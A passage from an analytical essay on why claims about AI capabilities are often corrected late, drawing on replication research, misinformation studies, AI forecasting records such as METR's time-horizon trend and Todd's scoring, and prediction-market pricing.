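Later evidence supported only weaker versions of the claims about GPT-4's percentile and A-Lab's new compounds, but it confirmed that Mythos Preview could write exploits. It also made two sceptical findings out of date, METR's finding of a slowdown and the released o3's low score on FrontierMath. Dismissing every OpenAI announcement would have been right for the ten Erdős problems in October 2025 but wrong for the unit distance conjecture seven months later.

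Some late findings stay useful because they're about a past event, such as GPT-4's bar exam or A-Lab's 2023 experiments. Findings about what AI can do now go out of date, and sceptical ones are more likely to. Once one model can do a task, its successors usually can too, whereas a model's failure is only weak evidence that the next one will fail. This is a reason to put a date and a model's name on every negative result, but not to believe a company's claim before anyone has checked it.

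### Why the table can't show how many AI claims are false

Three of the eight claims in the table were wrong as most readers understood them: GPT-4's percentile, A-Lab's new compounds and the ten Erdős problems. Such a table can include only claims that someone has checked, so it doesn't show that three in eight AI claims are false.

Suppose companies make 1,000 claims in a year, of which 100 are false. Checkers prefer claims that look suspicious, so they examine 18% of the false claims but only 2% of the 900 true ones. That makes 18 false claims and 18 true ones, and the share of checked claims that turn out to be false is

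18 / (18 + 18) = 50%

although only 10% of all the claims were false. If half of all claims were false and checkers chose at random, they would also find that about 50% of the claims they checked were false. Nobody could tell the two situations apart from the checked claims alone.

The bias can also run the other way. A false claim based on confidential data may never be properly checked, and Toner-Rodgers's paper might have gone unchallenged for longer if Elkan hadn't known the industry. The count also depends on how the claims are divided. OpenAI's bar exam announcement counts as true if the claim is that the model passed, but false if the claim is that it scored in the top 10%.

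Averaging the lags in the table has a similar problem, because it leaves out every claim that no one has checked yet. The date of a first check can also be misleading. AlphaChip would enter the table with a lag of 20 months, although the dispute over it has lasted more than five years.

To estimate the share of AI claims that are false, researchers would have to list all the claims made in some period, draw a random sample and try to check every claim in it, including the boring ones. They would also have to report how many they couldn't check, because leaving those out would bring back the same bias.

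## Why the first version of a claim outlasts its correction

People were still repeating GPT-4's 90th-percentile bar exam score in 2026, three years after Martínez posted his re-analysis. A correction like his can fail because few people hear about it, or because those who do don't fully change their minds. Researchers have barely studied either problem for claims about AI. The closest are two studies from 2026, one on how soon Reddit users ask for evidence and one on how far academic papers lag behind the newest models. The best evidence on what happens after a correction comes from medicine and psychology.

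### How soon Reddit users ask for evidence

In *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 865 threads about AI agents, started between 1 January and 6 February 2026 in two Reddit communities. People in r/moltbook mostly speculate and share experiences, while people in r/openclaw help each other set up and debug agents. Shi and DiFranzo measured how long each thread went before a commenter asked for or offered evidence, then compared the top quarter of threads by score with the rest.

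In r/moltbook threads where anyone asked for or offered evidence, the first such comment came within an hour in 27% of popular threads and 72% of the others. The median wait was about four hours in popular threads and 20 minutes in the rest. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that people see a high score and assume somebody else has already checked.

According to the paper's abstract, evidence was delayed or "entirely absent" in popular threads compared with others. The paper's results contradict the claim of absence. In r/moltbook, 33% of popular threads contained a request for evidence or an offer of it, compared with 16% of other threads. In r/openclaw, the figures were 54% and 35%.

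The delay also looks different once the threads with no such comment are included. In r/moltbook, the share of all threads that had one within an hour was

popular threads: 0.27 × 33.0% ≈ 9%

other threads: 0.72 × 16.1% ≈ 12%

The same calculation for longer periods puts the popular threads ahead:

| Share of all r/moltbook threads with a request for evidence or an offer of it | Popular | Other |
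|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 9% | 12% |
| Within 6 hours | 19% | 14% |
| Within 24 hours | 27% | 15% |
| At any time in the study | 33% | 16% |

A simple explanation is that popular threads get comments for longer, so their first request for evidence can come late. An unpopular thread may get one or two comments in the first hour and then no more.

The measurements are rough too. A program counted any comment containing a web address or a word such as "source", "link" or "proof" as a request for evidence, so it would count a remark about open source software. Shi and DiFranzo checked a sample of the matches by hand but don't report how many were right. In r/openclaw the median wait was 0.00 hours, which means less than 20 seconds. Nobody reads and checks a post that fast, so many of these comments were probably automatic messages. A score of only six was enough to count as "popular" in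 r/moltbook, and three was enough in r/openclaw.

Shi and DiFranzo's study shows only that people can discuss a claim for hours before anyone mentions evidence, and that in most threads nobody mentions it at all. They didn't record whether the claims were true or what readers believed. They propose an experiment in which people read the same claim about AI with a high or low score, and with evidence that appears early, late or not at all.

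### Old models in new papers

Academic papers about AI are often out of date when they appear. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models on tasks in medicine, law, programming, education and other fields. They used a language model to read the abstracts and compared its answers with a sample they had coded by hand.

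To compare models, they used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 is fixed at 150, and only the differences between models mean anything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0, for example, and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. For each paper they calculated

gap = score of the best model available at the time of testing − score of the best model tested

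The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the typical paper was about ten months behind at the time of testing. The gap grew by about four points a year.

But the 10.45 depends on a guess about when researchers ran their tests. Fewer than one in five of the papers available in full gave a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a delay of 180 days between testing and publication for the rest. If the usual delay is a year, the median gap falls to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a date, it was 3.52, or between three and four months of progress. Those papers may be more careful than average, and medical papers are much more likely than programming papers to give a date. Still, 3.52 is the safer estimate of how old researchers' models are when they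 test them.

The time it takes to publish adds to the gap. If Gringras and Salahshoor assume no delay between testing and publication, they are in effect comparing nearly every paper with the best model available on the day the paper came out. The median gap is then 14.84 points, or about 14 months of progress, and it hardly depends on the guess about test dates.

Testing an old model would matter less if abstracts made clear which model the researchers had used. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts generalize to "AI" or to language models as a group (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%), and that this is becoming more common. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realize that the study used a small, cheap model with its reasoning mode switched off. Even the full paper may not help, since only 21% of papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode said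 whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist to fix this.

The gap doesn't prove that any particular paper is wrong, or that a newer model would have done better on the same task. Gringras and Salahshoor tested the complaint that sceptics get their results by choosing old models, and found that papers with negative conclusions were no further behind than papers with positive ones (a difference of −0.29 points, with a range of −0.79 to +0.20). Still, a negative result from an old model is more likely to be out of date than a positive one.

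*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found a similar lag, measured in months instead of index points. They searched 11,628 medical research records and calculated the age of the newest model each study named. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in spring 2026. Some increase was inevitable, because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023. Both audits also count an unspecified "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, which makes some studies look more outdated than they were. When Gringras and Salahshoor took each paper's date into account instead, their median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01 index points.

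The most rigorous medical studies were among the most out of date. The median randomized trial tested a 21-month-old model, while the median preprint tested a three-month-old one. Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials, because 62% of the trials used a discontinued model family and the rest were no further behind than other studies. This argument isn't convincing. Only 22 trials used a current family, and slowness could explain why so many used a discontinued one, because a trial that began in 2023 and took a long time to publish would naturally have used GPT-3.5, which was later discontinued.

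### What newspapers print after a finding fails

Medical news shows more directly what happens to a claim after later research contradicts it. In *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (2017), Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues compared 156 studies that had made the news with later meta-analyses, which pool all the research on a question. Each study linked a disease to something such as a gene or a habit. The meta-analyses confirmed 49% of the studies, but only 34% of those that had been the first on their subject.

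Newspapers ran 234 articles about 35 first findings that didn't hold up. Only four articles covered a later study that found no effect and mentioned that it refuted the earlier claim.

Dumas-Mallet and colleagues also rejected a finding if the true effect was less than half as large as first reported, so some of the 35 findings were exaggerated rather than false. They searched only general newspapers in English, for only a month after each study came out, so they would have missed a magazine feature that looked back years later. Neither problem is likely to explain a ratio of almost 60 to one.

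An earlier study by some of the same researchers gives an example. In 1999 *The Lancet* published brain scans of six adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Compared with healthy people, they appeared to have 70% more of a protein that transports dopamine. Newspapers published 37 articles about the result, some of which presented brain scans as a possible test for the disorder. Eleven later studies and a meta-analysis didn't support the result, and newspapers published three articles about them in total.

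Gonon, Konsman and colleagues (2012), in *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False*, found the same pattern across the ten ADHD studies with the most coverage in the 1990s. Those ten got 223 articles, while 67 related studies got 57, and only one of those 57 articles reported that an earlier finding had been weakened. The famous studies were mostly in prestigious journals that reporters follow and the follow-ups were usually in less prominent ones, which may partly explain the gap in coverage.

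Corrections of AI claims have probably had better coverage than this, though nobody has done the equivalent count. Bloom's objection to the ten Erdős problems made the news within days, and the *Wall Street Journal* investigated Toner-Rodgers's paper at length. METR's slowdown finding may fit the medical pattern better, since its follow-up seems to have got much less attention.

### Whether scientists stop citing failed findings

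Even scientists, whose job includes keeping up with research, often cite a finding without mentioning that it failed to replicate. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) followed 80 papers in psychology, economics and general science whose experiments other teams had repeated. Papers that failed to replicate got about 16 more citations a year than papers that succeeded, and the gap didn't change significantly after the failures were published. Only 12% of the later citations that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked acknowledged the failure.

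*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* found that papers that failed to replicate had 153 more citations on average, but the press release exaggerated this, announcing that such papers "are cited 153 times more". In a 2024 blog post with the same title, Carol Ting pointed out that one failed replication doesn't prove the original finding was false, so sorting papers into replicable and nonreplicable on that basis is misleading. The citation gap may also not be general. *Revised* (2019), a blog analysis of the largest psychology replication project, found no significant difference in citations.

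Whether a paper's citations fall after it fails to replicate matters more for corrections. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared 228 papers that failed to replicate with their own earlier citation records. Citations were about 14% lower than expected after the failure, at 21 a year instead of 24, and the decline grew with time. They calculated that a study needs about 100 failed papers to detect the initial drop reliably. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had 40, so they could easily have missed it.

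Clark and colleagues can't be sure that the failed replications caused the 14% drop in citations, because other criticism of the same research was appearing in those years. If the replications did cause it, scientists do respond to corrections, but slowly, since about six out of every seven citations remained.

### What people believe after reading a correction

Psychologists have found that a claim can keep affecting people's reasoning after it is corrected. They call this the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the usual experiment. People read a report of a warehouse fire that blames carelessly stored flammable liquids. One group later reads that the liquids were not the cause, a second group gets no correction, and a third never reads about the liquids at all. Everyone then answers questions such as what could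 have caused the explosions. The first group relies on the liquids in its answers less than the second, but often more than the third.

The first version of a claim can outlast its correction even when people remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. People don't need a motive to resist the correction for this to happen. *You don’t have to tell a story!* suggests that they may never work the correction into their understanding of what happened, or may later recall the original claim without it. For example, someone could know that GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile score on the bar exam was wrong and still think of GPT-4 as the model that aced the exam.

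Researchers disagree about how well corrections work on scientific claims. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2023) combined 205 results from about 61,000 people and concluded that attempts to correct false claims were, on average, unsuccessful. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43. That range includes effects large enough to be useful, so the result doesn't show that corrections fail. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) disputed the conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) replied in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

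Whether a claim is positive or negative may also matter. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effect of positive and negative false messages equally, but the negative messages had initially affected people more strongly, so some of their effect remained. If people respond to AI news the same way, a false alarm would still influence them more after correction than a false report of success.

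### How far belief falls when few people hear the correction

A false claim can survive even if everyone who reads the correction accepts it. Suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that an AI system can do a certain task. If it can, the company will announce this 90% of the time. If it can't, the company will still announce it 20% of the time, through error or exaggeration. When the announcement comes, a sensible reader should raise the probability to

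(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%

Now suppose the claim was false, and a refutation reaches one reader in ten and lowers that reader's belief to 5%. The average belief is then

0.9 × 66% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 60%

None of these readers has reasoned badly, but nine out of ten haven't heard about the refutation. It would have to reach about 59% of them just to bring the average back to the 30% they started with.

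In this example, how many people see the correction matters much more than how convincing it is. If the continued influence effect left readers of the correction at 20% instead of 5%, the average would be 61%, almost unchanged. If twice as many people read the correction, the average would drop to 54%.

Even the assumption that a refutation reaches one reader in ten may be optimistic. In the newspapers they searched, Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found fewer than 2% as many articles about refutations as about the original findings. If a refutation reached only 2% of readers, average belief would fall from 66% to 65%.

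## What the delay does to expert forecasts, public fears and policy

Outdated claims are probably not the main reason people misjudge AI. Experts hear about corrections sooner than most people, but their forecasts of AI progress have been only somewhat better than the public's, and most of them also expected too little.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI's progress the most, and that AI researchers had also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

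| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
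| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical miss was even larger.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years, came closer than most forecasts, though many readers had thought it extreme. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Even they underestimated revenue. They expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

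Not every forecast was too low. Todd and most of the other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's estimate of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

### The miss on mathematics

The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey.

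People who answered similar questions under other conditions expected AI to solve a Millennium problem sooner, but still far too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper about a forecasting panel that Todd had joined, reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, shows a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters. That question also requires a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the forecast includes time for publication.

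A late correction can't explain this error, because in December 2024 nobody was withholding a test result that would have shown AI was about to solve such problems. OpenAI announced o3's 25% score on FrontierMath that month, but even a researcher who believed it at once would have learned only about problems with known answers. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving those problems and having new ideas, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

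Forecasters had one relevant claim from a company. In January 2025 the chief executive of Google DeepMind said the company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might do so within a year or a year and a half. Forecasters with high estimates often cited this statement, while those with low estimates mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. The proof came from a different company 20 months later. Todd also mentions a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few that anticipated AI's success in mathematics. Marcus, who had been right to distrust the o3 demonstration, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

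### Old evidence or doubt about the trend

Faulty evidence made Todd's FrontierMath forecast look worse than it was. He made it before Epoch corrected the faulty problems, when even a perfect mathematician might have scored only about 57%, so his 32% was equivalent to as much as

32 / 57.3 ≈ 56%

of the sound problems. On that basis he was 38 points too low instead of 62. But he was still too low, because the best model had passed 40% on the faulty version by the end of 2025, a year before his deadline.

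Todd's main explanation is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the faster pace continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but Todd had thought of it as more like one from 10% to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

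Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made a similar mistake with much fresher evidence. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. When Cotra made her forecasts in January 2026, the longest time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She chose 24, in case the recent speed-up was real. Within weeks, METR estimated that the new Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December.

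Cotra's data were only a few months old, so doubt about the trend explains her error better than outdated evidence does. But that doubt was itself partly a result of how slowly evidence about a trend builds up. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months on the slow trend and every four months on the fast one. After a year it will have grown by a factor of

slow trend: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3

fast trend: 2^(12/4) = 8

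so the fast trend is ahead by a factor of about 2.4. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which means the true figure could have been less than half the reported 12 hours or more than five times as much. A single measurement that noisy can't distinguish the two trends even after a year. Forecasters needed several, and until they had them it was reasonable to give the old trend some weight.

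In August 2025, two weeks after GPT-5's release, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AI time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete measured by how long they take people, were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. He had thought that very fast progress might bring eight-hour tasks by then. Since it hadn't, he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not much faster. About six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on METR's central estimate.

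Some people accepted the speed-up but didn't expect it to last. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every

12 / log₂(10) ≈ 3.6 months

and that is the rate METR still found in November, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. This forecast may yet come true in 2027, but so far it has been wrong for a reason unrelated to any delay in checking.

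### Fast progress on tasks that are fast to check

In METR's November report, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That is close to Cotra's January forecast and far below her March guess, but it isn't a fair test of either because METR had changed the tasks. METR had to change them because the newest models could do all but a few of the old ones.

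The trend is more reliable than the exact number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative tried. But errors in METR's estimates of how long people need for each task could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculated that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

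METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on judgment tasks to remain hard to establish.

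Todd's scores warrant caution because a review of the forecasts that have settled so far will contain many from the areas where AI has improved fastest. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Forecasts about those subjects are also the quickest to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a similar warning about its own finding that progress sped up after 2024. The bias can't explain everything in Todd's table, which includes revenue, because revenue doesn't depend on whether a computer can check an answer.

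Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks popular forecasts of how long a task AI can complete are far too high for real work. He compares extrapolations from METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, he calculates that the extrapolated length is 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. His estimate for the most advanced models on 1 September 2026 compares an extrapolated 26.7 hours with a figure for OpenAI that works out at about 12 minutes.

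Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, which looks high at 26.7 hours. Todd expects METR's 80% figure to reach about six hours by the end of the year. Some of the tasks employees gave the models may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But six hours is 30 times as long as 12 minutes. Forecasters could have been too pessimistic about benchmarks and too optimistic about everyday work, and the second error would take longer to discover.

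### Public fears

People can be afraid of AI and still underestimate how fast it is improving. Todd's scoring suggests that the public did underestimate the pace, but doesn't show whether this was because they had been reading outdated claims or because they expected the world to change slowly.

Fear can also spread before anyone outside a company can check the evidence. On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of whether AI was speeding up AI research at the company. According to Newsroom America, the study's claim that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there sparked fears of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Outsiders could see little of the basis for this claim because, as the study discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most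 informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Specialists reacted to the same study. A week later, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was "already much better at AI research than I had realized" and that he now expected this research to be fully automated sooner. He may well be right, since METR had seen the evidence even if he hadn't. But if the estimate is wrong, he and a worried newspaper reader will both have trusted it without seeing the evidence. Naam called the redactions irresponsible.

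*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Many of them presumably know the evidence well, so alarm is not just a sign that people are unaware of recent developments.

Fears about AI's effects on society can take much longer to settle than claims about test scores. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a story about the years up to 2026. He foresaw chatbots and AI agents, but he also expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said he had basically missed on propaganda, but that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing,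 because the people who run fake accounts don't publish their results. Collier noted that the platforms probably have data too, but Twitter wasn't sharing it. Five years after Kokotajlo's story, outsiders still can't measure how much AI propaganda changes people's minds.

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the forecasters with the best records earned them by predicting what AI systems would be able to do, and have done much worse on politics and culture. How the public will respond to a frightening incident is a question about politics and culture.

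None of this evidence shows opinion changing after a claim or its correction. Measuring such changes would require polls of the same population before the claim, after it and after the correction, and ordinary polls would often be too small. In the hypothetical example, the refutation reached one reader in ten and lowered average belief from 66% to 60%. If those figures were the shares of people who believed the claim, two polls of 1,000 people each could barely detect the change, because the margin of error on the difference is roughly four points. If the refutation reached only 2% of readers, belief would fall by one point, and each poll would need about 17,000 people to detect it.

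### Policy and the evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, a review written for policymakers, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that don't work and are difficult to remove. If it waits for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

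Officials rarely say which claim persuaded them, so it's hard to prove that a false claim led to a bad policy. Toner-Rodgers's withdrawn paper is an exception, because testimony to Congress, a Congressional Research Service report and Lagarde's speech all cited it.

The delay in checking explains some of the three citations better than others. The congressional witness cited the paper before even a quick check could have been completed, and could have avoided the mistake only by not relying on a new, unreviewed paper. The report and the speech came after MIT had begun its private review. A public notice of that review might have prevented both citations, but it would also have damaged a student's reputation before MIT reached a conclusion.

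All three documents are statements rather than decisions. Lagarde's speech, for example, does not link any European Central Bank measure to this study. The paper misinformed policymakers, but these documents give no sign that it changed a policy.

Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter biology safeguards is better documented, because the company said at the time that it could no longer rule out a danger. So the delay affected this decision, but it didn't mislead anyone, because Anthropic knew the evidence was missing.

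Greenblatt's post records how one researcher interpreted GPT-5, so the model's reception in August 2025 doesn't count as another case of an effect on policy. Showing one would take a document in which an official cited the reception as a reason to act or not to act.

### When it is better to wait

Many early claims about AI are wrong, so it is often sensible to wait until they have been checked. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most publicized predictions. By August 2026 five had been settled, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

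Five forecasts are a small sample, and the site chooses attention-grabbing ones, which are probably less reliable than average. A missed forecast can also be wrong only about the date. If company leaders' six-month predictions tend to come true within 18 months, a government can safely ignore the date but should still prepare for the event.

Whether to wait depends on how likely the claim is, what a mistake would cost and how long the check will take. Suppose a government hears that a new AI model makes a certain kind of fraud much easier, and thinks there is a 20% chance that this is true. A rule to prevent the fraud would cost $100 million, all of it wasted if the claim is false. If the claim is true, every month without the rule costs $20 million. A check will settle the question in *m* months. The expected losses are then

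acting now: 0.8 × $100 million = $80 million

waiting: 0.2 × $20 million × *m* = $4 million × *m*

(If the claim is true, the government pays for the rule either way, so that cost drops out of the comparison.)

Waiting for the check costs the same as acting now if the check takes 20 months. If it takes four months, as Epoch's retest of o3 did, waiting costs $16 million and is clearly the better choice. If it takes 31 months, as the wait for the biology trial did, waiting costs $124 million and the government should act now.

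Waiting is harder to justify when a rule is easy to undo or the harm is large. If the government could drop the rule after wasting only $10 million, the expected loss from acting would fall to $8 million, and waiting would be better only if the check took less than two months. The same two-month limit would apply to the original $100 million rule if the harm were $200 million a month.

The calculation assumes that the check, when it arrives, gives a clear answer about the AI models people are using at that time. The biology trial didn't, so a government that had waited 31 months for it would have accepted the downsides of waiting and still had to decide without a clear answer.

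## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

In the fraud example, the government's decision depended on its estimate that the claim had a 20% chance of being true. Officials could get such an estimate from a prediction market, where people bet on whether a later test will confirm a claim. The economist Robin Hanson proposed markets like this for science in the 1990s, partly to counteract beliefs that are popular but inaccurate, according to *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*

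### How the market sets a price

Take OpenAI's claim in December 2024 that o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath. A contract could have paid $1 if Epoch tested the public version of o3 by 30 June 2025 and it scored at least 20%, and nothing otherwise. If that contract sold for 60 cents, traders as a group would be giving the claim about a 60% chance of passing. Anyone who thought the chance was higher could expect to profit by buying. (The contract would have paid nothing, because o3 scored about 10%.)

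Few people will want to bet on a question this narrow, so a trader may not find anyone to trade with. A sponsor can solve this with a program that always offers to sell both Yes and No contracts. A common choice is the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders have bought *q*₁ Yes contracts and *q*₂ No contracts, the program calculates

C(*q*) = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*))

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of a Yes contract is

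e^(*q*₁/*b*) / (e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*))

which is 50 cents before anyone has bought anything. The sponsor chooses *b*, and a larger *b* means that it takes more money to move the price.

Suppose *b* is $1,000 and the first trader thinks the claim has an 80% chance. She should buy Yes contracts until the price reaches 80 cents, which takes 1,386 of them. They cost her

$1,000 × (ln 5 − ln 2) ≈ $916

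or 66 cents each on average, because the early ones were cheaper. If the test confirms the claim, she collects $1,386 and makes $470, which the sponsor pays. If it doesn't, she loses her $916.

The sponsor loses most when traders push the price almost all the way to the right answer, but the loss can't exceed *b* ln 2, or about $693. That is far less than the $1.9 million the biology trial cost, but it is also the most that all the traders together can win. A share of $693 wouldn't pay for two months of work tracing a bar exam percentile, so a sponsor who wants traders to do real research has to choose a much larger *b*.

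### What a long wait does to the price

Traders can't use their money until the test is over. At 5% interest, a contract with a 90% chance of paying $1 in two years is worth

0.9 × $1 / 1.05² ≈ $0.82

today, so someone who reads the price as a probability will think the chance is 82%. With a wait of four months, like the one for Epoch's retest of o3, the contract would be worth 89 cents. With the biology trial's 31 months it would be worth 79.

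The wait for a payout makes unlikely claims look more likely than they are. If a claim has a 10% chance, the No contract is worth only 82 cents after accounting for the wait, so traders stop buying it at that price. The program's two prices always add up to $1, so Yes stays at 18 cents. A sponsor can remove most of this distortion by paying interest on the traders' money.

### How well markets predict replications

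The best evidence that prediction markets work comes from psychology and economics, where researchers have bet on whether published experiments would replicate. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four of these projects, including one led by Anna Dreber and two by Colin Camerer. Traders received tokens worth real money and usually had two weeks to trade. A final price of 50 cents or more counted as a prediction that the finding would replicate.

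| Findings | Number | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics (Camerer) | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology (Forsell) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The markets did clearly better than a coin toss overall, but in economics they did no better than assuming that every finding would replicate. Prices were also too high, averaging 63 cents when only 49% of the findings replicated. The same people had given estimates in surveys before trading began, and in two of the four projects the surveys were just as accurate, so a sponsor may get much of the benefit from a survey alone.

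DARPA, the US military's research agency, then paid for a much larger programme called SCORE, which started in 2019 and collected forecasts for about 3,000 social science papers. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the markets were right 78% of the time and a method based on group discussion 76%. Each figure uses the measure on which that method scored highest, so both are probably slightly too high.

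Related projects did worse. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) found that final market prices were right for 69% of 29 claims, while the starting prices, based only on the original papers' p-values, were right for 76%. The difference is only two claims, but trading didn't improve accuracy. In an earlier DARPA programme, markets were right about 50% of 22 tests. Those tests applied established theories to new situations instead of repeating old experiments, and tests of new AI systems are often more like that than like replications.

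In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and replication results. They called the predictions "far from perfect" and thought that running the replication was much more informative. People can therefore reasonably act on a market price while a check is under way, but the price is a poor reason to cancel the check.

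### Forecasts of AI in 2025

Forecasting tournaments and surveys also produce probabilities, but without trading. Epoch AI reviewed one in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
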